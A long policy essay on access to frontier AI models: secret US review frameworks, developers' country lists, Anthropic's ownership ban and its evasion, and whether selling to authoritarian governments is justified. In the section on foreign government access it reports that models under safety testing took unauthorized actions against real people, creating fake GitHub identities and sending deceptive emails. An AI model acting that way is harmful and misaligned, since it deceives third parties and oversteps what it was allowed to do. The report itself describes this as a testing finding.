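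The voluntary system became more definite on August 4, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies agreed to a framework at the White House, which the administration decided not to publish. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either term. Officials from several agencies can review such a model for up to 30 days.

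The framework can also apply to successors of the models that prompted it. Selected American organizations may get a new model some weeks before foreign governments or anyone else, and those governments may never learn why.

### Which foreign governments have access

Since July the main restriction has been on Mythos 5. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 went on general release that month, with no special limit on foreign governments. The remaining restriction probably matters very little to a ministry that wants a chatbot to help with permits or schoolwork, but it matters a good deal to a national cybersecurity agency.

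Britain's AI Security Institute is the clearest case of a foreign government body with access. It helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. In July it tested Mythos 5 and Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, with important cyber safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer could not do.

Those tests also show that a friendly government can cause harm by accident. The institute gave the models internet access, and the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, such as creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

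The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was invited to join Project Glasswing but learned after the June order that it could no longer have access, while some project members kept access to the older Mythos Preview. Techzine infers that Anthropic was deciding organization by organization, on criteria it had not made public. Chatham House presumed in early July that the EU would now regain access.

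In June, G7 governments also discussed a scheme under which only certain countries would count as trusted partners. Such a scheme could make access depend on a country's alliances, as access to chips partly does. The US list of trusted partners was still secret when Nolan wrote in August, so outsiders could not tell which foreign ministries, security agencies or banks were on it, if any.

### Should the government control access?

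The case for some government check is fairly strong for a model with Mythos 5's abilities. Anthropic says the model is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Glasswing partners found 10,000 flaws with the earlier version, and an attacker with the same tool might have found any of them first. A hostile military could use such a model to prepare attacks on power grids or banks. US intelligence agencies may also know that a harmless-looking foreign company works for that military, which a developer would struggle to discover for itself.

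Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process that Congress has set out in law.

The argument supports a delay better than a permanent ban. In June, Anthropic expected other companies to have models of the same class within six to twelve months, and some of them might release theirs without safeguards. Keeping Mythos 5 from attackers until then gives defenders time to repair their software. But the shutdown in June also took the model away from American and European defenders. Shutting out only the allied defenders would still make that time less useful, because Americans and Europeans run much of the same code.

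Critics of the current system object most to its secrecy. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling". Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the administration increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keeping the cyber tests classified has some justification, since a detailed account of officials' concerns could help an attacker. That reason doesn't apply to the rules for choosing trusted partners. A foreign government can't meet a security standard it has never seen, and nobody can check whether officials apply the standard evenly.

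Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a temporary control stating which technical abilities make a model subject to licensing, so that every developer and customer would know which models need a license. Kessler seemed unenthusiastic about further rules when a congressman pressed him about the agency's priorities, and replied that more regulation does not amount to more national security.

The secrecy has also made it harder to settle whether Commerce was punishing Anthropic, as some suspect. The Pentagon had already labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and the two were in court over it. The think tank CEPA points out that both the US and British governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its release. Officials restricted a competitor's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, two weeks later, which is some evidence against a purely personal motive. But they made a request of OpenAI, while they sent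 Anthropic a letter. An official says they had tried a request with Anthropic first, so a refusal by the company may explain the difference as well as a grudge does.

Chatham House, more concerned about the allies, argues that shutting out foreign governments' AI safety institutes weakens the shared evidence countries would need in an AI-caused crisis. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, replies that Europeans should not read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them, since it may have reflected a real security concern, even if the response was misguided. He is probably right about the motive, because the order treated all foreigners alike. But for a ministry planning to run public services on an American model, the motive matters less than the fact that the service stopped within hours.

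A ministry in that position may start looking for another supplier. William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls push buyers toward foreign alternatives and encourage other countries to develop them, as happened with night vision equipment and communications satellites. He also thinks selling freely would let American technology leak to China and Russia. He doesn't expect any technical safeguard to hold forever, and he sees no clearly better policy than staying ahead.

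Chinese open-weight models make the problem worse for Washington. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, and Commerce cannot cut off a government's access to one it has already downloaded. The best Chinese open-weight models still trail the strongest closed models at complex attacks, as British and American tests of Kimi K3 found, so a hostile military that is refused Mythos 5 does lose some capability. A ministry that mainly wants a chatbot loses much less by switching, and it can also keep an open-weight model in reserve while still paying for the American one.

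## Applying developers' country lists and ownership bans

A buyer that satisfies US export law must also meet the developer's own rules. Developers publish lists of the countries they serve, and each treats any place not on its list as an unsupported region. Anthropic also checks who owns the buyer. Both rules are company policy, so a developer can change them without approval from Congress or BIS.

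### Which countries are on the lists

Developers list the countries they support, and readers must infer which ones are excluded. OpenAI says it publishes no separate list of unsupported places. The table compares Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?*, as it stood in April 2026, with OpenAI's and Google's June 2026 lists for software developers building on their models.

| Places | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
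|---|---|---|---|
| China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria | No | No | No |
| Venezuela | No | No | Yes |
| Afghanistan, Myanmar | No | Yes | No |
| Central African Republic, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Nicaragua, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Yemen | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes | Yes |

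Anthropic's list is the most restrictive of the three and leaves out 13 countries that OpenAI supports. A ministry in Ethiopia could build on OpenAI's or Google's models but not on Anthropic's. Being left off Google's list does not necessarily rule out access, because Google suggests that people in unlisted countries try its cloud platform, Vertex AI, which has its own terms.

None of the three lists comes with reasons. US sanctions probably explain why Iran, Cuba and North Korea are left out, but no general US ban stops a developer from selling chatbot subscriptions in China. The companies must have other motives for leaving China out, which could include Chinese regulation as well as security. The lists don't copy US export law either. All three developers support Iraq and Lebanon, which are in the arms-embargo group, D:5.

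A cloud company that sells another developer's models may set different limits on who can use them. When OpenAI began blocking traffic from China in 2024, Microsoft said that eligible Chinese customers could still use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, which hosted them in data centers outside China.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

A country list alone has the same gap as a country rule for chips, because a Chinese company can buy through a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic banned such purchases on September 4, 2025, in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*.

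The first sentence covers companies and organizations "whose ownership structures subject them to control" from a region where Anthropic doesn't permit its products, wherever they operate. The London office of a Beijing company is therefore barred, although Britain is a supported region. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* describes the ban as applying to countries the United States classes as adversaries, but Anthropic's wording covers every unsupported region, so the Kenyan subsidiary of an Ethiopian bank would also be barred.

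Under the second sentence, the ban "includes" any entity more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. A customer above that threshold is automatically barred, but the word "includes" means that one below it can still be barred if its owners control it in some other way. Because the rule refers to headquarters, a Chinese group cannot avoid the ban by registering its parent company in a tax haven while running it from Beijing.

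Read literally, the ownership threshold in the 2025 text applies only to stakes that companies hold, so a stake held by a rich individual or a government fund might not count. The current policy removes most of that doubt. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), it applies to customers majority-owned or controlled by people or organizations in an unsupported region. It also applies to any customer registered or headquartered there.

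In November 2026, several Russian outlets reported this policy as a new ban. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) reported that Anthropic would cut off organizations under Russian control from November 12, including those that reach Claude through cloud platforms. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) checked archived versions of the policy and found that the page had not changed since May. A revised usage policy did take effect on November 12, but Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the changes as clarifications. By Meduza's reading, the existing policy already bars employees of a company registered in Russia from using Claude, even while they work in a supported country.

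Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the regional policy part of the contract. The customer must answer reasonable requests to verify its identity and use, and Anthropic can suspend the customer's access if it reasonably believes the customer has broken the policy. Anthropic accepts no liability for losses from a suspension. It can also end the contract without giving a reason, on 30 days' notice, so even an eligible customer has little protection under the standard terms. A government placing a large order might negotiate better terms.

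### Why Anthropic looks at owners

Anthropic mainly argues that companies controlled by an authoritarian state such as China may have to share data with the government or help its intelligence services, and that moving an office to Singapore doesn't free them from that. It fears that their subsidiaries could use Claude to build applications that end up serving a hostile military. The subsidiaries could also use Claude's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation.

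Anthropic adds that Chinese firms could then compete worldwide with trusted American and allied firms. This last reason is partly commercial, since Anthropic would face that competition.

However, an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban's effect on revenue would be in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). The executive also expected Anthropic to lose some business to competitors, The Decoder reports. Since Anthropic was willing to give up that much revenue, it probably believes a good part of its own security argument.

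The Decoder called Anthropic the first major US AI company to make such a change. OpenAI and Google had not added an ownership test to their country lists by June 2026, although their other terms or individual contracts could contain one. OpenAI has since tightened its checks on outside platforms that connect users directly to its models, such as services that route each request to one of several models. EconoTimes reports that from November 20, OpenAI reviews these platforms, which must meet its safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations.

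### Working out who controls a customer

Suppose a Chinese firm owns 60 percent of a holding company in Singapore, and the holding company owns 70 percent of a business that wants to use Claude. Multiplying the two stakes gives the Chinese firm's share of the customer's profits:

0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42

The customer is plainly under control from China and so fails Anthropic's rule, even though 42 percent ownership seems to fall below Anthropic's line. The Chinese firm can outvote everyone else at the holding company, which can outvote everyone else at the customer. The Chinese firm can therefore choose the customer's directors and, through them, its managers. Anthropic gives no formula for indirect ownership, but this case doesn't require one.

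Multiplying ownership stakes would make a poor test on its own, since an owner could lower the result by adding layers of companies. If the Chinese firm held 60 percent at each of three levels, it would keep control while its share of the profits fell to 21.6 percent.

The US Treasury's 50 percent rule for sanctions avoids this problem by tracing ownership one company at a time. The Treasury treats a company as sanctioned if one or more sanctioned parties together own at least half of it. It then counts that company's stakes in other companies in full. If the Chinese firm in the example were under such sanctions, the holding company would also be treated as sanctioned because the firm owns 60 percent of it, and so would the customer because the holding company owns 70 percent of it.

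Tracing each link is not always stricter, though. Suppose the Chinese firm owns 40 percent of the customer directly and 45 percent of a holding company that owns another 40 percent. Adding the direct and indirect shares gives:

0.40 + (0.45 × 0.40) = 0.58

The Treasury's rule would not cover the customer, because it would count only the 40 percent held directly. A 45 percent stake in the holding company is too small for the holding company's own 40 percent to count. Anthropic could refuse the customer by multiplying the 45 percent stake by the holding company's 40 percent and adding the result to the direct 40 percent. It could also decide that an owner with 40 percent of the votes and a strong influence over another 40 percent has control.

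The Treasury's rule covers ownership but not control, while Anthropic's covers both. The Treasury's rule is easier to apply because a seller can settle most cases from a list of shareholders, whereas control depends on voting rights and how the other shareholders behave.

### Hard cases

A joint venture owned 51 percent by a Gulf state fund and 49 percent by a Chinese technology company would pass Anthropic's numerical test. It should probably pass the control test too if the fund can outvote its partner on all important decisions, but it should fail that test if the shareholders' agreement lets the Chinese company appoint the chief executive or most of the board. A 49 percent stake gives its holder much more control when thousands of small investors hold the rest, because few of them vote and the largest shareholder usually wins.

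An evenly split joint venture is harder to judge. The Treasury would count a 50 percent stake, while Anthropic's threshold is more than 50 percent. Each partner can usually block the other, so neither has full control, and Anthropic would have to decide whether a veto is enough for its ban to apply.

If three Chinese firms each own 20 percent of a customer, none of them controls it alone. But Anthropic's text refers to "companies" in the plural, which suggests that their stakes count together, as they would under the Treasury's rule. This also fits Anthropic's reasoning, since one government could put pressure on all three. The reasoning fits less well if the owners are Chinese, Russian and Iranian, because no single government could direct the customer, yet their combined 60 percent would still exceed the ownership threshold.

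A government fund is an easier case because the current wording covers organizations of any kind. The ownership rule bars a company that is 60 percent owned by a Chinese state fund, but not one that is 60 percent owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, because Saudi Arabia is on Anthropic's list of supported countries.

Anthropic's restrictions also apply to customers who buy Claude through a cloud company. Anthropic's (2024) terms for Google Cloud customers already limited use to supported countries, and The Decoder reports that the ownership ban covers organizations that reach Claude through cloud services. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which governs what people may do with Claude, also applies to these customers. The restrictions are difficult to apply in practice because the cloud company signs up and bills the customer, so it probably knows more than Anthropic does about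 who the customer is.

### Why Gulf state companies pass

The ownership test depends entirely on the country list. All six Gulf monarchies are on the list, so Humain, Qai and G42 can pass the test even though Gulf states own or heavily influence them. The US headquarters rule for chips works similarly.

Anthropic's argument about compulsion could also apply to countries on its list. A company owned by the Saudi state would find it hard to refuse its government, probably harder than a private Chinese company would. Anthropic may see the Gulf states as friendlier to the United States, or less able to build a rival model by distillation, but it doesn't explain the choice in its list. If it removed Saudi Arabia from the list, every company under Saudi control would become ineligible at once, including subsidiaries in Europe.

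Gulf companies that resell computing power pose another problem because their customers may be Chinese. Under Anthropic's standard terms, a customer can't resell Claude without approval, and the people it serves must also comply with the regional policy. Humain, for example, would not be allowed to buy access for itself and pass it to a Chinese company's office in Riyadh, but Anthropic would have to rely partly on Humain to prevent that.

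### Evasion and enforcement

Chinese companies seem to have kept using Claude after the ban. In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that several had unauthorized access, including the payments company Ant Group, which used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code "through workarounds", according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026). The reports also named ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Chang's *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (2026) describes access through overseas entities and cloud services. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* mentions VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and Microsoft Azure.

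The 2025 ban was meant to stop access through overseas subsidiaries. In mid-June 2026, Anthropic accused entities affiliated with Alibaba of a massive distillation campaign. If the accusation is right, the ban, then nine months old, had failed to prevent one of the main harms it targeted. It may still have made such campaigns slower or more expensive, but outsiders can't easily measure that.

Anthropic responded to the July reports by expanding its detection systems and closing accounts. It had begun checking users' identities in April, and some must provide a government ID and a selfie. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that unauthorized resale or access from an unsupported region can trigger a check.

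The results have been uneven. One paying user said Anthropic accepted a Chinese passport but later withdrew access. Another passed a review on October 31 and lost the account after a second review on November 12. Others kept using Claude after showing Chinese passports. Russian passport holders have also reported bans, according to Meduza. Unlike the US order of June 2026, which covered all foreigners, the policy restricts individuals by location, so a Chinese citizen living in France should be able to use Claude. Anthropic may have had other evidence against the people it removed, or it may have made mistakes. By November 12 it had published no totals for checks or closures, so outsiders can't estimate how often either happens.

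A passport check also does little to enforce an ownership rule, because it identifies the user, who may be a Singaporean employee of a Chinese subsidiary. To find the parent company, Anthropic needs company registers and shareholder agreements, and a share sale can change the ownership after the account opens.

OpenAI's published enforcement rules mostly concern location. *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* says the company may block or suspend accounts for using its services from an unsupported country or offering them there. Customers from supported countries may have trouble logging in while traveling. A Chinese-owned office in Singapore would not break a location-based rule just by opening an account.

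Sovereign customers are easier to check than most, because a state company that signs a large contract in public can't readily hide its owner. Evasion is more likely to come from smaller accounts, or from whoever uses the computing capacity that a state company resells.

### Harmless companies

The ownership test also excludes companies that pose no apparent danger. For example, it would bar a Chinese-owned furniture maker in Singapore from using Claude to answer customers' emails, even if its managers had no connection with the Chinese military. Anthropic argues that a company under Chinese control would struggle to resist legal pressure from Beijing, wherever it operates and whatever the people who work there would prefer.

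This reply works well for a cloud company or a telephone network, which holds data that an intelligence service would want, but less well for the furniture maker, whose emails are unlikely to interest one. The risk of distillation is a better reason to refuse even businesses like the furniture maker, because distillation depends on access to Claude's answers, which any account can provide. But Anthropic could also watch for the huge volumes of questions that distillation requires, and allow small customers who stay below a limit. That would be fairer to them, but it would require more monitoring and lead to more mistakes, since a patient attacker could spread the questions over many small accounts.

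The reasoning is weakest for companies from the poorer countries on Anthropic's unsupported list. Anthropic says it fears authoritarian adversaries and rival AI developers, and it is hard to see how those fears apply to a Kenyan business with an Ethiopian parent. Exempting such owners would reduce Anthropic's security only slightly.

The Decoder points out that companies that fail the test can still use strong Chinese models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. It expects the ban to have little effect inside China until American developers can train on far more computing power than Chinese hardware allows. Access to these models reduces both the ban's harm to the furniture maker and its ability to hold back a Chinese military supplier.

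## Deciding whether the form of government matters

A government can satisfy US export law and pass a developer's country and ownership checks without holding free elections. OpenAI and Anthropic both say democracy matters to them. OpenAI offers governments what it calls "democratic AI", and Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states in developing AI, but neither position commits the company to selling only to democracies.

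### What OpenAI means by democratic AI

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries on May 7, 2025, aiming for ten projects in the first phase. It offered partner countries a version of ChatGPT customized for their citizens and help building data centers at home. OpenAI said it wanted to spread democratic AI, meaning AI that people develop, use and deploy in ways that protect long-standing democratic principles. Its examples of these principles were the freedom to choose how one works with AI, free competition, and "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control".

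The definition doesn't address how a partner's rulers come to power, so a monarchy could qualify. But a monarchy's promise not to amass control would be less credible than an elected government's. An elected government that abuses AI may lose in court or at the next election. If the ruler appoints the judges and never faces voters, the seller may be the only party able to object, and objecting could put its contract at risk.

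The first partner was the UAE, a federation of seven hereditary monarchies. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, which announced a data center project in Abu Dhabi later that month, described the program as "rooted in democratic values, open markets, and trusted partnerships". The company's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) went further, saying that the project "anchors the region's democratic AI rails". Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights and civil liberties, gave the UAE 18 points out of 100 and classed it as Not Free, according to *The US government has most to gain from ‘OpenAI for countries’*, a critical opinion article in the Financial Times.

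Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, presented the program as one side of a contest, telling Axios that the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI. He identified the autocratic version as China's in his foreword to OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025). In this usage, "democratic" describes where the AI comes from and the limits its maker puts on it, so an Emirati official using ChatGPT would be using democratic AI regardless of the UAE's form of government. This reading makes OpenAI's statements consistent, but it also means the public can learn very little from the label about what the customer will do.

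Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, put more emphasis on the customer's independence. On a panel in Malaysia with G42's technology chief, he said of partner countries, "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering" (Schwartz, 2025, *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*). This offer is attractive to a government worried about depending on an American company. But it is in some tension with the promise about amassing control, because a government that steers the technology largely decides whether the technology increases its power.

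Customization raises the same difficulty. The Preamble's *The Myth of "Democratic AI"* asks whether ChatGPT would discuss dissent, religious freedom or the rights of women and minorities in the same way in every country. OpenAI's localization policy of February 2026 partly answers this by forbidding changes to the substance of the facts. It also forbids using OpenAI's models to erode participation in civic processes in any country (OpenAI calls these limits red lines). But a government can still require an omission by law, and a notice explaining the omission doesn't give the user the missing information.

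The US government influences OpenAI's choice of partners. Axios reported at the launch that the company would work closely with the government to determine where its technology could go, and OpenAI thanked President Trump for making the Emirati project possible. Kazakhstan signed its memorandum with OpenAI on November 6, 2025, during its president's visit to the United States, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Joins First Global Cohort of OpenAI Edu Initiative*. When Chile signed a year later, OpenAI credited support from a Commerce Department export program in which it is an anchor partner. If Washington favors a partner for diplomatic reasons, OpenAI's own view of that partner's government may matter little, and outsiders can't easily distinguish OpenAI's judgment from Washington's.

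### Anthropic and Gulf money

Anthropic's public argument mainly concerns which countries build the most capable AI. In *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, the company argues that the political system of the country that builds the most advanced AI will shape the rules for using it. Its main worry is repression, because authoritarian rulers could use powerful AI instead of relying on human enforcers.

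This argument leads mostly to policies on chips. Tarun Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, said that current decisions would determine whether advanced systems emerge in democracies with the rule of law or in authoritarian states. He asked senators to remember one point, which was about access to advanced chips. Anthropic also applies the idea to its own facilities. On its *Policy* page, it says it is exploring data centers "in other democratic countries". If Anthropic means that phrase as a condition, it would rule out a project like OpenAI's in Abu Dhabi.

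In July 2025, WIRED obtained an internal message in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He accepted that this would "enrich dictators", The Decoder reports, and wrote that he was not thrilled about it. Amodei had earlier argued that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, partly to prevent human rights abuses in authoritarian countries. Anthropic had also previously turned down Saudi money, according to The American Bazaar.

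Amodei changed course because of the scale of the funds. He put the capital available in the Middle East at $100 billion or more, according to Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI*, and he thought Anthropic needed some of it to keep up with competitors. He described the investment he wanted as narrow and purely financial. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

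A company can consistently accept an authoritarian state as a passive investor while refusing to sell it surveillance tools, though critics treated the memo as a betrayal of Anthropic's stated values. An investor gets a share of the profits, whereas a customer gets to use the technology and gains whatever power it gives over other people. If Anthropic refuses a Gulf fund's money, the fund can buy shares in another company and may end up no poorer, but a police force that can't buy Anthropic's best model may have to make do with something worse.

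The distinction is weaker if the investor gains influence. A fund can have influence without a board seat, because a company that expects to raise money again has a reason to keep its past investors happy. If a ministry in the same country then asks for an exception to the usage rules, the people deciding will know that the fund invested in the last round and may invest in the next. A purely financial contract can't rule out this kind of pressure.

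From the start, OpenAI combined business in the UAE with investment from it. Under their 2025 agreement, the UAE was to host a data center and invest in OpenAI's infrastructure in the United States. Anthropic has kept business and investment further apart in public. Besides its work for all three branches of the US government, it lists government agreements with Britain, Australia and unnamed "other allies". But Claude is available in all six Gulf monarchies, so Anthropic's country list does not rule out sales to their governments.

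### What the written rules require

OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships, published on July 8, 2026, do take account of the form of government, but they cover only national security and law enforcement. OpenAI says that being an ally or partner of the United States "is not enough on its own". It will also consider democratic governance, individual rights, respect for human rights, oversight, the strength of the country's legal framework and the risks of the particular use. The company admits that some important US partners don't fit well into a framework based on democracy, and says that in their case strategic alignment may count but should not be decisive.

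OpenAI weighs these factors but doesn't say how much each one counts. An authoritarian partner could pass if the other factors were favorable enough, and a democracy could fail if it wanted the models for something dangerous. OpenAI can also narrow, suspend or end a partnership if a government's conduct keeps conflicting with the principles.

OpenAI says it should not deploy powerful systems where "no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee their use", a provision that could turn out to be stricter. Authoritarian states usually have auditors and inspectors too, but they answer to the ruler. If "appropriate" means independent of the ruler, the provision would keep OpenAI out of police and intelligence work in most absolute monarchies. It would exclude hardly any government if an inspector inside the interior ministry is enough.

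Some of the prohibitions also depend on the customer's law. OpenAI will not support retaliation against people for the "lawful exercise of rights". In a country where insulting the ruler is a crime, local courts would not consider a critic's speech lawful. The prohibition would protect that critic only if OpenAI applied an international standard, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it will. Governments have less room to use their own laws to avoid OpenAI's bans on helping with crimes against humanity and other gross human rights violations.

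OpenAI expects individual decisions to make the principles clearer, much as judges' rulings develop the common law. But it promises to share those precedents with "the company", so outsiders may never see how it resolved a difficult case. An authoritarian government wanting to know its chances, or a citizen wanting to object, would then have only the general principles to consult.

Outside national security and policing, the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic describe mostly restrict how their models are used. OpenAI's usage policies bar mass domestic surveillance, and OpenAI (2026), in a statement published by Amnesty International, says it also designs its models' standards of behavior to prevent persecution. Anthropic prohibits using Claude for censorship or disinformation. These restrictions apply equally to a Danish ministry and a Saudi one. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reviews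 what an advanced model can do and whether its safeguards are sufficient before deploying it, according to *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026). A model can pass this review before anyone knows which governments will buy it.

A rule about how governments use AI also covers democracies that misuse it, but somebody has to notice the misuse. With hosted access, the developer can at least look for suspicious requests. The rule is much harder to apply to a data center, because a government buying computing power need not say what every chip will do over the next five years. OpenAI's principles seem not to apply the democracy test to such a purchase unless the government buys the capacity for its police, army or intelligence services.

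### Which governments have partnerships

The list of countries with announced deals is better evidence than the companies' language. The table groups these countries by what the deal covers and by whether voters can replace the national government, a cruder measure than a Freedom House score.

| Developer | Country | What the deal covers | Can voters replace the government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Argentina, Australia, Norway, South Korea, United Kingdom | Data centers or other computing capacity | Yes |
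| OpenAI | Germany | AI tools for government agencies | Yes |
| OpenAI | Estonia, Greece, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago | Education | Yes |
| OpenAI | Chile, Ireland, Italy | Skills training and help for start-ups | Yes |
| OpenAI | Singapore | Education | In law, yes, but one party has won every general election since 1959 |
| OpenAI | Jordan | Education | Only in part, because the king appoints the prime minister |
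| OpenAI | Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan | Education | Not in practice |
| OpenAI | United Arab Emirates | Data center, ChatGPT nationwide, education | No |
| OpenAI | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Netherlands, Poland, South Korea | Trusted access to AI for cyber defense | Yes |
| Anthropic | Australia, United Kingdom | Formal agreements with the government | Yes |

Excluding cyber defense deals, OpenAI has deals in 18 countries, and in 13 of them voters can clearly replace the government. The other five include the UAE, which received both OpenAI's education program and one of its data centers, so authoritarian rule does not disqualify a country from either.

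The deals vary widely in substance. Chile's is non-binding and sets no investment, according to *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026). Estonia already has ChatGPT in every secondary school. Some of OpenAI's partners in the other countries are companies, such as NEXTDC, a data center operator that is to build the computing capacity in Australia. Counting countries therefore gives a memorandum about training the same weight as a multibillion-dollar building project.

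A list of accepted customers also can't show how often a developer turned governments down, since companies seldom announce refusals. Suppose 60 democracies and 10 authoritarian governments had approached OpenAI. If it made deals with 13 of the democracies and five of the authoritarian governments, it would have accepted authoritarian governments more than twice as often. If 50 authoritarian governments had approached it, the same deals would suggest a strong preference for democracies. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said it was selecting countries for its next education group and invited governments to apply. Knowing which governments applied would be much more informative than knowing only which ones OpenAI selected.

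Democracy seems most likely to have influenced decisions about access to AI for cyber defense. In *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), OpenAI named eight countries whose governments had joined its trusted access program in the previous month, along with European Union bodies, and described a growing cyber partnership with Britain. All nine countries are democracies. Anthropic's early partners for Claude Mythos Preview show a similar pattern, since none of the 14 countries the Financial Times named was in the Gulf.

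But all nine of OpenAI's cyber partners are also military allies of the United States, so either democracy or the alliance could explain the choice. The UAE's absence is weak evidence that closeness to OpenAI was not enough. No foreign government had a more prominent partnership with the company, but the program was only a month old and the Emirati government may not have asked to join. Outsiders could better judge which factor counts if OpenAI made a deal with a democracy that has no US alliance, or with an authoritarian partner.

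### Adversaries and authoritarian governments

Much of the confusion over these decisions comes from treating "authoritarian" and "adversary of the United States" as the same thing. A country is authoritarian if its people cannot remove or effectively restrain their rulers. It is an adversary if its government works against American interests. China is both, while the UAE is authoritarian but a close American partner. A democracy can also become an adversary, and an embargo would then apply to it even if its elections were free.

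Calling a government an adversary gives a different reason to refuse a sale than calling it authoritarian. An adversary might use AI to attack American networks or strengthen its army, so refusing the sale protects Americans and their allies. An authoritarian government might use the same system to find dissidents, so refusing protects people who live under that government. US officials have strong incentives to prevent attacks on Americans, but weaker incentives to protect foreign dissidents, who can't vote in US elections and whose own government is the buyer.

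Anthropic's *2028* makes both arguments, one about a rival's power and one about its form of government. It says it focuses on the Chinese Communist Party because of China's size and army, and because no other country besides the United States has such well-funded and talented AI laboratories. None of these reasons applies to a small Gulf monarchy. Yet Anthropic also says it is concerned about "any powerful authoritarian political systems with access to frontier AI systems". If an American company sold a small authoritarian state enough computing power, the sale might eventually help that state fit this description.

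For the largest deals, a country's alignment with the United States appears to matter much more than whether it is a democracy. If the UAE formed a military alliance with China, American officials would almost certainly stop the chip exports, and OpenAI could hardly go on describing the country as an anchor of democratic AI, even though its form of government would not have changed. If the UAE instead became a democracy and stayed friendly with Washington, its access to chips would probably change very little.

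### The case for engagement

Supporters of selling to authoritarian governments can argue first that the sales benefit those countries' citizens. Jordan's AI education assistant, Siraj, has reached more than a million students and 100,000 teachers, according to OpenAI's figures from May 2026. In Kazakhstan, 84,000 educators have completed training, and 44,000 active users sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month, or about 34 each. Azerbaijan's Ministry of Science and Education plans an AI tutor for more than 500,000 students, starting with a limited pilot.

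These numbers measure use, and a pupil can use a tutor often without learning much. OpenAI is studying the effect on learning with researchers in Estonia, where more than 20,000 students are taking part. Even so, it would be hard to justify denying Kazakh teachers a tool that Estonian teachers find helpful just because Kazakhs can't vote out their president. There is a smaller risk in supplying these tools. Azerbaijan's platform will give the ministry real-time data on students' performance, which could help it support struggling schools but also accustoms officials to watching individuals through AI.

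The best reply to the argument that sales benefit citizens is that it supports selling only some products. A school can use a hosted chatbot, which the developer can monitor and switch off, without a local data center containing tens of thousands of chips. A seller could provide the chatbot and refuse to sell the chips, and students would lose almost nothing.

Another argument for engagement is that governments will otherwise buy from China. Anthropic says that Chinese surveillance exports have already helped autocrats in other countries stifle dissent, so a customer that America turns away might end up with tools with fewer restrictions. The argument is weaker for chips than for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.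 Chinese laboratories complain that they are short of chips themselves.

Anthropic favors strict export controls, so it has a reason to stress how little China can supply. Beijing could also decide that winning over one rich Gulf state was worth taking chips away from its own developers, and a single customer needs only a small fraction of world production. The resulting shortage for Chinese developers would partly offset Washington's loss.

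Working with a government might also give the seller influence over it. OpenAI says that carefully structured work with governments can reveal gaps in their laws and help agencies write better guidance. In August 2026 it promised $5 million in training, technical support and credits to help democratic oversight bodies examine how governments use AI for national security. This could help where a parliament or an independent court has the authority to investigate such use. It offers little to people in countries without such bodies, and OpenAI's principles give no example of an authoritarian government that became more accountable because it bought AI.

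### The case for exclusion

The main argument against selling is that AI could make repression last. If AI lets a ruler stop depending on soldiers and officials who might refuse orders, the government may be much harder for later generations to remove. A seller can end its contract after five years, but that won't restore the opposition if the technology has already helped the ruler eliminate every organized opponent.

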